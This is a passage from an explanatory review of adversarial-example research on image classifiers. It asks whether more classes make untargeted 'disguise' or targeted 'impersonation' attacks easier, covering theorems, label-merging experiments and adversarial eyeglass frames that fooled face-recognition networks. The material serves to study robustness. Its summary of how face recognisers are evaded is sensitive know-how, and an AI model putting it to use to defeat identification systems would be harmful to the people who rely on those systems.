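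| Number of classes K | Disguise: within distance 1 of another class | Impersonation: in the target class or within distance 1 of it | Impersonation: share of the other points within distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 68% | at least 84% | at least 68% |
| 10 | at least 89% | at least 39% | at least 32% |
| 1,000 | at least 98% | at least 2% | at least 1.7% |

With two classes the first and last columns agree, as they should, since the two aims are then the same.

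All these figures are lower bounds, which makes them much better evidence about disguise than about impersonation. If at least 98 percent of points are within reach of a disguise, no classifier can protect more than 2 percent. But if the lower bound for impersonation is 2 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 100 percent. The calculation does show that a target can be that hard to reach in the latent space, because the bound is exact when the target's region is a half-space. The disguise bound can be exact only for two classes, because every region would have to be a half-space, and three or more half-spaces can't fill a space without overlapping.

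The formulas can be solved for the latent distance that guarantees success on half of the points. For disguise, this distance is 0.67 with 2 classes, 0.36 with 10 and 0.20 with 1,000. For impersonation, leaving out points already in the target class, it is 0.67, 1.41 and 3.09 for the same numbers of classes. Both distances change slowly for a 500-fold increase in classes, and Fawzi and colleagues note that their bound on the average distance falls only logarithmically with the number of classes. With d = 100, as in their experiments, a typical latent vector has a length of about 10, so even 3.09 is less than a third of that length.

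Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that arguments of this kind work only for untargeted attacks, because a point near the edge of its region probably has just one other region next to it. The calculation above suggests that these arguments also cover a chosen target, but with a guarantee that weakens as K grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) have since proved a bound for chosen targets under different assumptions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

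### What the theorem leaves out

Real networks are easier to fool than the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator and three classifiers on photographs of house numbers, which have ten classes. The theorem guarantees that, for a quarter of the images, the label can be changed by moving the latent vector at most 1.6 percent of its typical length. In practice, 0.6 to 0.7 percent was enough for the three classifiers. The gap was far wider for unrestricted changes to the pixels, where the guarantee was 36 percent of a typical image's size but 0.4 to 1.4 percent was enough. Most of the classifiers' weakness in pixel space must therefore come from something other than the number of classes.

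The smoothness assumption is also open to doubt. The theorem holds for any classifier, including human vision, so the paper argues that if people can't be fooled by small changes, no smooth generator with a very long latent vector can describe natural images.

The number of classes, K, matters in the theorem only because a larger K makes each class smaller. Suppose one of 1,000 classes contains half of all images and the other 999 share the rest equally. The guaranteed share of images that can be disguised within distance 1 is then 83 percent, down from 98 percent when all 1,000 classes are the same size. Within the big class, the share is 68 percent, the same as with two equal classes.

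An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an attacker who can change an input only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. For linear classifiers, they proved that the smallest disguise within the subspace is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one, where d is now the number of input values. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, where δ is a small number the reader chooses. At δ = 0.001, this lower bound is 97.8 percent for 10 classes but below zero for 1,000, where the theorem therefore guarantees nothing.

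K appears in that formula because the proof adds up a separate chance of failure for each class. A smaller δ restores the guarantee while loosening the bounds only slightly. With 1,000 classes, δ = 0.000011 brings the guarantee back to 97.8 percent. When m is 250, the ratio of the two distances can then range from 0.81 to 1.31 times √(d/m), instead of 0.85 to 1.22 times. The dependence on K therefore comes from the method of proof and isn't evidence that more classes make disguise harder. The theorem also compares two kinds of disguise, so it doesn't show how the difficulty of either one changes with K.

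### Retraining moves the old borders

The second premise was that the old scores stay fixed when a class is added. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) call classifiers that behave this way *marginal classifiers* in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*. Each class's score depends only on that class and its own training examples, so the classifier compares classes only when it picks the highest score. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method once common in spam filters, is marginal, but multilayer neural networks, decision trees and the usual multi-class form of logistic regression are not.

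Some face-recognition systems do satisfy the premise. They use a fixed network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score each person by how close the photograph's embedding is to that person's stored embedding. Enrolling Lena in such a system adds one stored embedding and changes nobody else's score, so the shrinking argument holds exactly.

A network that learns all its classes together has to be retrained to recognise Lena, and retraining changes the weights behind every other score. The border between Ines and Paul can then move either way. Learning more faces might teach the network features that separate these two better, which would make disguise harder, or the network might have to squeeze the old classes closer together. We can't tell which will happen from geometry alone, so we need experiments that train networks with different numbers of classes.

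### How many rivals are real

Even when the old scores stay fixed, many of the new classes make no difference, as with Tomas in the example. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an extreme case with three classes. The attacker can move each point by at most 1, and the third class is more than 2 away from the other two. The attacker can make the first two classes indistinguishable but can't make the third indistinguishable from either, so the problem reduces to one with two classes. To extend their results to curved borders, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard likewise set aside classes whose border with the true class is far away or doesn't exist.

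It therefore helps to ask how many *effective* rivals a class has. Accuracy without an attacker offers a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues derived a formula for the expected accuracy of a marginal classifier with k classes randomly sampled from a larger population. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) expresses it as the chance that an input's true class outscores one random rival, raised to the power k − 1 and then averaged over all inputs.

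Accuracy with many classes depends on how the true class's losses are spread across images, as well as on their average rate. Suppose the true class beats a random rival 99.9 percent of the time. If that is the chance for every image, accuracy with 1,000 classes is 0.999^999, or 37 percent. If instead the true class beats every rival on nine images in ten and loses to 1 percent of rivals on the tenth, the average chance is still 99.9 percent, but accuracy with 1,000 classes is 90 percent because the losses are concentrated on a tenth of the images.

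The same reasoning works for disguise. Within some fixed limit on the perturbation, let q be the share of images for which the attacker can push one randomly chosen rival above the true class. If the rivals were independent and all images equally vulnerable, a disguise would succeed on a share of

S = 1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1)

With q at 1 percent, S is about 9 percent for 10 classes and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000. If only 60 percent of disguises succeeded in an experiment with 1,000 classes, the 999 rivals would be equivalent to about 91 independent ones, since 1 − 0.99^91 is 0.60. In general, the effective number of rivals is ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − q).

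The effective number of rivals can be far below K − 1 for two reasons. Similar classes tend to be near the same images, so a photograph of one terrier breed that is close to the border with a second breed is probably close to the border with a third, and the third adds little. Some images are also far from every border. The effective number also depends on the perturbation limit, because a larger limit brings more rivals within reach.

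Distant classes may matter just as little to an impersonator. Xiao and colleagues describe each region by the smallest set of planes that encloses it. A new class can make a target harder to reach only if its plane cuts into the target's region.

### Many regions with the same label

In the linear example Paul's region was a single corner, but in a deep network one label can have a great many separate regions. The number of regions matters more than the number of labels. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with only two labels, which alternate like the squares of a chessboard across a latent space divided into cells of side 1. In 100 dimensions, at least 63 percent of points lie within 0.01 of the other label. Their general theorem for two classes guarantees only 0.8 percent at that distance.

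Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, found signs of a similar abundance around real images. He found single perturbations that, when added to every image in a batch of up to about 160, gave each image its own randomly chosen label from ImageNet's 1,000. He explains this with a rough model in which a random perturbation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving an image into the desired class. The chance of doing so for 100 images at once is then 1 in 10^300, so there must be around 10^300 regions near each image for such a perturbation to exist. Divided among 1,000 labels, that would still leave 10^297 regions for each target. The estimate is crude, and the perturbations were large by the usual standards, so this is evidence that an attacker can reach a chosen class, but not that a small perturbation is enough.

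Shamir and colleagues do find that impersonation gets harder with more classes, though they measure difficulty by the number of input values changed, not by distance. A network turns its inputs into K scores, one for each class. To set all K scores to chosen values, an attacker needs about K adjustable inputs, plus one more to get past points where the network's response changes abruptly. On handwritten digits, which have ten classes, their algorithm could turn a 7 into any other digit by changing the same 11 of the 784 pixels, but it failed with 10. For disguise, they cite work in which changing a single pixel fooled a network on most images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that also has ten classes.

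The K + 1 figure is what this method needs, and impersonation may require less, because the attacker only has to give the target the highest score, not fix every score. The paper also allows pixels to take any value, including ones no real image could have. It gives a counterexample to the idea that more labels must mean more changes. Twenty planes can divide a space into over a million regions. If each region has its own label, then in a space with more than about 250 coordinates, changing two coordinates is typically enough to get from any region to any other. The number of changes needed then depends on the 20 planes and hardly at all on the million labels.

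### Merging labels

Merging labels makes disguise harder if the merger includes the true class, and makes impersonation easier if it includes the target. Suppose the camera reports departments instead of names and gives each department the highest score among its members. In the example with Ines, Paul and Olga, if Ines and Olga both work in accounts, being taken for Olga no longer counts as a disguise. Ines has to reach Paul's region, and the smallest change needed for disguise rises from 0.71 to 5. If instead Olga and Paul both work in sales, Ines can pass as someone from sales by reaching Olga's region, and the smallest change needed for impersonation falls from 5 to 0.71. Merging any other two colleagues affects neither number.

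That last point doesn't hold if the system adds the members' probabilities instead of taking the highest score. If Ines has a probability of 0.4 and two colleagues have 0.3 each, the camera identifies her correctly when all three have separate labels. If the two colleagues share a label, their combined probability of 0.6 exceeds her 0.4, and the camera misidentifies her even without an attack.

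## Experiments that vary the number of classes

Geometry alone can't predict what happens when a network is retrained with more classes. Three early studies measured the effect for two to ten classes. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, and Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on increasing numbers of classes. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, merged the labels of a ten-class dataset. All three studies found that networks with more classes were easier to attack, but they held different things constant.

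| | Sun and colleagues | Li, Fan and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| How K changes | adds classes in label order | adds digits in order, starting with 0 and 1 | merges labels, from ten down to two |
| Training | ordinary | ordinary | adversarial |
| Number of training images | grows with K | grows with K in one run, stays at 10,000 in the other | same for every K |
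| Accuracy without an attack | counts only images the network classified correctly | roughly equal for every K | varies slightly |
| Orders of classes tried | 1 | 1 | 20 |

In adversarial training, a common defence, the network trains on altered images produced by attacking it, so that it learns to label them correctly.

### Adding classes

Sun and colleagues used four attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. On all three datasets, the share of images that kept their correct label under attack fell as K rose, although Sun and colleagues acknowledge some random variation.

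The training set grew along with K, so extra data alone could have caused some of the decline in robustness. In another experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues kept the classes fixed and changed only the number of training images. Robustness first fell and then rose as the data grew. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, conclude from tests on datasets such as CIFAR-10 that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Counting only correctly classified images removes differences in ordinary accuracy but, as noted earlier, can hide part of the effect of adding a class.

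Li, Fan and colleagues trained two series of networks on MNIST digits to account for the effect of the amount of data. The first series used all the available images, about 6,000 per digit, so the total grew with the number of classes. The second always used 10,000 images, so the number per digit fell from 5,000 with two classes to 1,000 with ten. Accuracy under an FGSM disguise attack fell as the number of classes grew in both series, so neither a growing total nor a shrinking number per digit can alone explain both declines. They chose MNIST because a network can classify any subset of its digits about equally well, and FGSM because a stronger attack might have hidden the differences between networks.

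Their design doesn't control for how similar the classes are. The first network only had to tell 0 from 1, which look very different, while the last also had to tell 4 from 9 and 3 from 5. Another experiment in the paper shows how much this can matter. It compared three sets of 11 classes, each with 1,000 training images per class:

- random noise sorted into bands of brightness;
- ordinary objects from ImageNet;
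- photographs sorted by the editing style applied to them.

The network for brightness bands was the most robust and the one for editing styles the least, although K was 11 for every network, so something other than the number of classes also affected robustness. Averaging over many orders of the classes, as Qian and colleagues did, can reduce this problem.

### Merging labels

If the chosen class was "dog", for example, Qian and colleagues trained one network to separate dogs from everything else, a second to separate dogs, cats and everything else, and so on until all ten classes had their own label. They repeated this for 20 random orders of the classes. They trained every network on the same photographs and changed only the labels.

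They then tested every network on the same two-way question of whether an image showed a dog. An attack succeeded if it made a network label a dog as anything else (a disguise) or label another image as "dog" (an impersonation). Changing a label from "cat" to "aeroplane" didn't count. If the scores had stayed fixed, splitting up the other classes wouldn't have moved the border around "dog", so any difference had to come from retraining.

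The networks with more labels were easier to attack. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made them only a little more robust, but reducing it to four or two helped much more. The study reports disguise and impersonation together, so its result isn't evidence about disguise alone. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so unless the test set was rebalanced, about nine in ten attempts were impersonations of the chosen class.

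Accuracy without attacks showed the opposite trend. When Qian and colleagues trained the networks in the ordinary way, those with more labels were slightly more accurate on the two-way question.

Qian and colleagues also built a ten-class classifier from ten separate networks, each trained to recognise one class, and chose the class with the highest score. The number of classes was still ten, but the combination usually resisted attacks better than a single ten-class network. With ResNet-18 and perturbations limited by Euclidean distance, it classified 63.6 percent of images correctly under attack, against 61.7 percent for the single network. With a smaller architecture, the figures were 55.5 and 47.5 percent. The combination has about ten times as many parameters, but they doubt that size explains the gain, because the larger ResNet-50 was about as robust as ResNet-18.

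Two other papers found that finer labels made networks *more* robust. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and those of MNIST into odd and even digits. They trained one network on the two group labels and another on all ten classes, then attacked both on the two-group classification. The network trained on ten classes resisted better on both datasets. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a similar result for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 fine labels in 20 broader groups. It compared a network trained directly on the groups with one trained on the fine labels, whose scores were added within each group. The network trained on fine labels was harder to attack at every perturbation size tested.

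Li, Pan and colleagues also explain how this can happen, using a simplified model in which images form k clusters divided between two labels. They prove that a small network trained on the two labels responds to the average of the clusters in each group, so an attacker can succeed with a perturbation of roughly √(d/k), where d is the number of input values. When each cluster has its own label, the network learns the clusters individually and resists perturbations up to roughly √d. The researchers also construct another network that classifies every cluster correctly but is as easy to attack as the one trained on two labels, so finer labels don't guarantee robustness.

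One difference that might explain why these results conflict with those of Qian and colleagues is that both papers used ordinary training, while Qian and colleagues used adversarial training. Finer labels may help a network learn useful features in ordinary training but make adversarial training, which is already harder, too difficult.

The second difference is how the papers got a two-way answer from a network with many labels. Qian et al. used the highest-scoring label, while the other two papers added up the scores in each group. The two methods can give different answers, as in the earlier example of colleagues who shared a label, so an attack can change one answer without changing the other.

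Recent work also suggests that the effect of merging labels on ordinary accuracy depends on the size of the dataset and the network. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks learned to separate two broad classes, each made of four smaller ones. Training on the smaller classes gave better accuracy only when the dataset was small, and it suited larger networks better than smaller ones.

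### Tests with hundreds of classes

The three early studies use at most ten classes. Newer experiments use many more, but they rarely vary only the number of classes or measure how often attacks succeed. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) trained networks on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but it tests a method for detecting attacks. It therefore reports how many altered images the detector caught (over 98 percent, with no notable effect from the number of classes), not how many fooled the network.

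*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) ran the same attacks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on Imagenette, which has ten of them. Even with defences in place, accuracy fell more noticeably on ImageNet as the attacks grew stronger. Before any attack, the networks classified only about 80 percent of ImageNet images correctly, much less than on Imagenette. ImageNet also contains many similar classes, so the comparison changes the number of classes, their similarity and the accuracy before attack all at once.

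The number of classes in the attacker's own model can also matter. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models with 2, 14 or 25 classes on images collected from the web, and tested whether attacks on them transferred to other networks. Attacks built on the two-class substitutes lowered the other networks' accuracy by an average of 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the attack's design. Jalwana and colleagues argue that published transfer rates are too high because researchers usually give the attacker the real system's training data and list of classes.

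Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, suggests another reason networks with many classes could be vulnerable, besides having more borders between classes. The usual final layer of a network multiplies the image's features by a list of weights for each class. An alternative measures the distance between those features and a typical point for each class. On CIFAR-10, a tiny perturbation could make the usual layer's accuracy collapse while the distance-based layer stayed accurate. But distance-based layers generally do worse on large datasets with many classes, because they respond less to small differences. If separating many similar classes takes a more sensitive final layer, an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. Wang's experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of classes, so they can't show how much this matters.

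### Eyeglass frames and recognisers of 10, 143 and 2,622 people

In early experiments from 2016, Sharif and colleagues used eyeglass frames to compare disguise with impersonation on the same three face-recognition networks, of which they had full knowledge. The largest network recognised 2,622 celebrities and was trained on about 1,000 photographs of each. The other two recognised 10 and 143 people, including the three team members who later wore the frames. Both reused most of the largest network's layers, with a new final layer trained on about 40 photographs per person.

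The first tests were digital. The team chose 20 people at random from each of the two larger networks and all ten from the smallest, and altered three photographs of each. When they could change the whole face, both disguise and impersonation always succeeded, even on the largest network. When they could change only the frames, the success rates were:

| People the network recognises | Disguise | Impersonation of a random target |
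|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,622 | 100% | 91.67% |

The last figure is 55 out of 60 attempts. Each person had three photographs and one target, so the five failures could have come from as few as two people. Sharif and colleagues conjecture that other classes lie between some attackers and their targets, so that an impersonator has to cross several class boundaries. This fits the argument that new classes shrink the target's region, but the large network was also trained differently from the others.

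Three of the researchers also tested printed frames on their own faces, in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression. Each wearer had one randomly chosen target per network. The last column counts only the images in which the target's probability also passed the network's acceptance threshold, which was 0.85 for the 10-person network and 0.90 for the 143-person network.

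| People the network recognises | Wearer | Disguise | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

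The choice of attacker and target affected impersonation success far more than the number of classes did. Average success was higher with 143 people (72 percent) than with 10 (64 percent). This is the opposite of what we would expect from the geometry, but three attacker-target pairs per network are too few to establish a trend.

Wearer C's results on the smaller network also came from larger frames, which covered 10 percent of the image instead of about 6. None of his disguise attempts on that network had worked with the ordinary frames. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because he was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, so glasses of any kind made the network more likely to recognise him. On the network with 143 people, his disguise always worked with ordinary frames. The larger group probably included other people with glasses, so here the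 extra classes may really have helped the disguise.

The thresholds stopped the two weakest impersonations completely, made two others succeed less often and had no effect on the two that had always succeeded. They also caused the networks to reject some legitimate users. The networks accepted the right person about 92 percent of the time. On the 143-person network, a threshold strict enough to eliminate false acceptances of people who weren't attacking would have cut that figure to 41 percent.

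Impersonation was harder than disguise even with only ten people to recognise. On the commercial service Face++, which the team trained on the same ten people, randomly coloured glasses immediately disguised several images. Impersonation required a search, which succeeded for all four pairs tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The team tested these attacks only digitally.

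Newer work with more classes also finds large differences between targets. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which studies black-box impersonation of object classes, reports success rates from about 20 to 75 percent across five targets on one ImageNet network. It attributes this range to networks recognising some classes by features, such as colour, that are hard for an attacker to imitate.

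### Better-matched networks in the 2019 follow-up

In 2019, Sharif and colleagues trained four new networks that allow a better comparison between different numbers of classes. They trained two networks for each of two architectures, VGG and OpenFace, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, with about 40 photographs per person. Their new attack used a neural network that generates frames resembling real glasses. They compared it with their 2016 attack, a version of that attack that limited the change to each pixel, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within a much tighter limit. The table gives digital success rates for 10 people, then for 143.

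| Attack | Disguise, VGG | Disguise, OpenFace | Impersonation, VGG | Impersonation, OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 90% |
| 2016 attack | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 98% | 100% → 88% |
| 2016 attack with a limit | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 82% | 87% → 78% |
| PGD | 37% → 53% | 43% → 85% | 10% → 3% | 13% → 11% |

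Impersonation succeeded less often with 143 people in all eight comparisons, though some differences are well within the margin of error. Disguise succeeded every time except under PGD, where it succeeded more often on the larger networks. The biggest increase, from 43 to 85 percent, could also be due to the larger OpenFace network being less accurate to begin with, at 86 percent compared with 100 percent for the smaller one. Even glasses not designed to fool the larger network caused errors 22 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the smaller one.

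The study's success thresholds may also have exaggerated the effect of K. A disguise succeeded if it pushed the true person's probability below 0.01, and an impersonation succeeded if it raised the target's above 0.92. Adding classes lowers the probabilities of all the old ones even if their scores don't change, which makes the disguise threshold easier to meet and the impersonation threshold harder.

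The physical tests avoid this problem because their main success rates depend only on which name the network ranks first. Three wearers moved their heads while a camera filmed them, and each tried one disguise and one impersonation on each network. Compared with the 2016 attack, the generated frames raised the average success rate of disguises from 67 to 97 percent and of impersonations from 31 to about 70 percent. But when an impersonation failed, the team sometimes tried another random target, up to four in all, so the 70 percent figure overstates the chance of impersonating a person chosen in advance.

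Averaged by network size, the published success rates for impersonation are 80 percent with 10 people and 55 percent with 143. The team also had to try 13 targets for six impersonations on the larger networks, compared with 9 on the smaller ones. For disguise, the average success rates are 96 percent with 10 people and 99 percent with 143. Both differences in average success are in the direction the geometry suggests, but each average covers only six attempts, and individual impersonation rates on the larger networks ranged from 3 to 99 percent.

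Sharif and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the physical tests, adjusting for head position, lighting and other factors. They estimated that the odds of success were 0.62 times as high on the 143-person networks as on the 10-person ones. But the model combines disguise and impersonation, so we can't tell from this estimate whether K affects them in opposite ways.

A cleaner experiment would take one trained network and ignore some of its outputs. The remaining scores would stay the same, so any change in an attack's success would be due to the number of classes. For the failed impersonations on the 2,622-person network, researchers could keep only the outputs for the attacker and the target and run the attack again. If it then succeeded, the other people's classes had caused the earlier failure.

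## How much more impersonation costs than disguise

An attacker who can see inside a network nearly always succeeds at either aim, but impersonation requires a larger change to the image, typically one and a half to three times the distance a disguise needs. For an attacker who can't see inside, impersonation fails more often and takes more queries than disguise, and the gap is usually much wider.

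### Distances on 10 and 1,000 classes

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured how much they had to change each image to reach the easiest target class, an average one and the hardest. Because they set κ to 0, reaching the easiest class is the same as disguising the image. The table gives the changes as Euclidean distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

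| Images | Classes | Easiest target (disguise) | Average target | Hardest target | Average ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

The attack never failed. The 6.9 for ImageNet is probably too low, because the experiment tried only 100 random targets per image.

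The ratios are largest for ImageNet, but factors other than the number of classes could explain this. The CIFAR-10 ratios are about 50% larger than the MNIST ratios, even though both datasets have ten classes. The ImageNet network also had a different design and took images with 87 times as many values as CIFAR-10's.

The gap also depends on how the attacker measures the change. On ImageNet, a disguise required changing 48 pixels, while impersonation required changing 410 for an average target and 5,200 for the hardest, or 108 times as many as a disguise. The largest change to any single value was only 2.5 times as big for the hardest target as for a disguise (0.01 against 0.004). This fits the earlier example in which Paul became harder to reach by Euclidean distance but not by largest change.

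A weak attack makes impersonation look harder than it is. In the same experiments, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, disguised every ImageNet image, but it reached the average target only 2 percent of the time and never reached the hardest. When the attack took many small steps, it reached the average target 99 percent of the time and the hardest 98 percent, which shows that the single step failed because it searched poorly.

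### The same images at four resolutions

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a much larger white-box comparison, designed to show how the gap changes with the number of pixels. They used three collections of images:

- VegSeed, 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes;
- Food-30, 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes;
- ResynthDB, 17,411 AI-generated images in 10 classes, one for each image generator.

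They shrank every image to squares 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide, so that the content stayed the same while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 480,000. They trained each of four architectures on every collection at every resolution, once with no defence and once each with adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and a denoising filter, which made 192 networks in total.

Their attack moves an image in small steps and stops as soon as it succeeds, to estimate the least distortion each image needs. They reported the mean squared error that is enough for 90 percent of the images. For impersonation, they attacked every target class in turn, leaving out images that belonged to the target class or already had its label. They published the comparison between disguise and impersonation only for the most robust network at each resolution, which is 12 of the 192 networks.

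The next table gives the mean squared error needed for impersonation divided by that needed for disguise. The number in brackets is the square root of this ratio, which is the ratio of distances, because mean squared error grows with the square of the distance.

| Collection | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
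| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

An average target was never more than twice as far away as the nearest wrong class, and the hardest target was at most about two and a half times as far. The study found no pair of classes between which an attack was practically impossible. The changes were also small. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, the root-mean-square change to pixel values was about 1.7 steps on the usual 255-step scale for a disguise and about 2.5 for impersonating an average target. At 64 pixels, the figures were 6.6 and 12.9.

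On VegSeed and Food-30 the ratio mostly fell as resolution rose, but on ResynthDB it fell and then rose above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations there were extremely small. A change of network is at least as likely an explanation. The most robust ResynthDB network was a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an EfficientNet at 256, and at 400 a network built on CLIP, an image encoder that first resizes everything to 224 pixels. The most robust network on VegSeed also changed between 64 and 128 pixels. Only on Food-30 was the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the most robust at every resolution. The ratio of distances for an average target fell at every step there, but only from 1.89 to 1.62 overall.

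Part of the gap may come from how the researchers searched for attacks. They tuned the step size for disguise but kept it fixed for impersonation, which could have made impersonation look somewhat harder than it is.

The experiments don't show how the gap depends on the number of classes, because each collection appears with only one number of classes. At 64 pixels, the collections with 10, 15 and 30 classes had ratios of 3.46, 3.82 and 3.56. This suggests no trend, but the collections also differ in many other ways.

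### A bound on the extra distance

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the gap might shrink. If each of an image's n values lies between 0 and 1, all possible images form an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. The theorem uses a property of such cubes called concentration of measure. If a set fills at least half of the cube, at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies farther than ε from the set. This bound is 4.3 percent at ε = 1 and 0.00035 percent at ε = 2, however large n is. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 693 apart when n is 480,000.

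This applies directly to disguise. If the region labelled "Ines" fills less than half of the cube, the rest fills more than half, so nearly every point in her region is close to a point with a different label.

Paul's region may be far smaller than half. Let V_0 be a volume that every class's region reaches or exceeds. The proof widens Paul's region in two stages, first by a distance just over

ε_0 = √(ln(1/V_0) / π)

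After this first stage, the widened region fills at least half of the cube. If it didn't, the points outside it would fill more than half, and by the concentration property, less than V_0 of the cube could lie more than ε_0 away from them. But Paul's whole region lies that far from them and has volume at least V_0, a contradiction. Widening the region by a further ε then takes in all but e^(−πε²) of the cube, just as for disguise.

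The last step turns volumes into probabilities. If the images of class i have a probability density of at most U_i anywhere in the cube, then a random image of that class either already has the target label or can reach it within a distance of ε + ε_0, with probability at least

1 − U_i · e^(−πε²)

The guarantee for a chosen target therefore needs a radius only ε_0 larger than ε. With K classes, V_0, the smallest region's share of the cube, is at most 1/K. In the best case, where V_0 equals 1/K, ε_0 is 0.93 for 15 classes and 1.48 for 1,000, whatever the number of pixels. It grows slowly as the target shrinks, and would be 8.6 for a region filling 10^−100 of the cube.

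If the mean squared error of the first part, ε²/n, is fixed, the radius ε grows with the square root of n while ε_0 stays the same, so the ratio (ε + ε_0)/ε approaches 1. With 1,000 equal regions and an error of 0.0001, the ratio falls from 2.3 for images 64 pixels on a side to 1.2 for images 400 pixels on a side.

### How far the theorem explains the measurements

The theorem holds only if V_0 stays the same as n grows, so the number of classes, K, has to stay fixed while the images get larger. The formula would still work if K grew somewhat, because ε_0 depends only on the logarithm of K. A more serious worry is that a target class's share of the cube could shrink exponentially with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give every class a substantial share. But nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like static, and training on photographs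 doesn't require a network to divide static evenly among its labels.

The overhead also vanishes only relative to a growing radius. If the distance needed for a disguise stays about the same as resolution rises, the theorem does not imply that the ratio will fall. The published errors, converted into distances, show that the distance stayed roughly the same on ResynthDB, where a disguise needed 0.9 at 64 pixels and 1.3 at 400, but rose from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30.

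By the same conversion, the extra distance for an average target on Food-30 grew too, from 1.7 to 3.2, although ε_0 for 30 equal regions is 1.04 at every resolution. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a distance that is enough for each aim, while real disguises may need much less. The ratio fell because the distance needed for disguise grew by a larger factor than the distance needed for impersonation, not because the extra distance stayed constant.

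Of the theorem's assumptions, the one about density fits real images least well, as the researchers acknowledge. To test it, they made at least 30,000 variants of each class's images by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them, and measured the volume of a box just large enough to hold them all. They write this volume as e^(−λn). If images from a class occupy such a tiny part of the cube, the density there must be at least e^(λn), and the guaranteed probability is positive only if the mean squared error exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96, so the error would have to exceed about 0.25 and 0.93 respectively. An error of 0.93 is close to that of turning every black value white and every white value black. In the experiments, errors below 0.005 were enough even for the hardest targets, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these images at realistic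 distortions.

So the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. They show a moderate white-box gap that often narrows with resolution, for reasons still unknown.

### Why a disguise transfers more easily

Suppose Ines can't inspect the classifier in the office camera, so she trains a substitute and designs glasses that make the substitute identify her as Paul. At the door, the real camera identifies her as Olga. Her impersonation failed to transfer, but the glasses still worked as a disguise.

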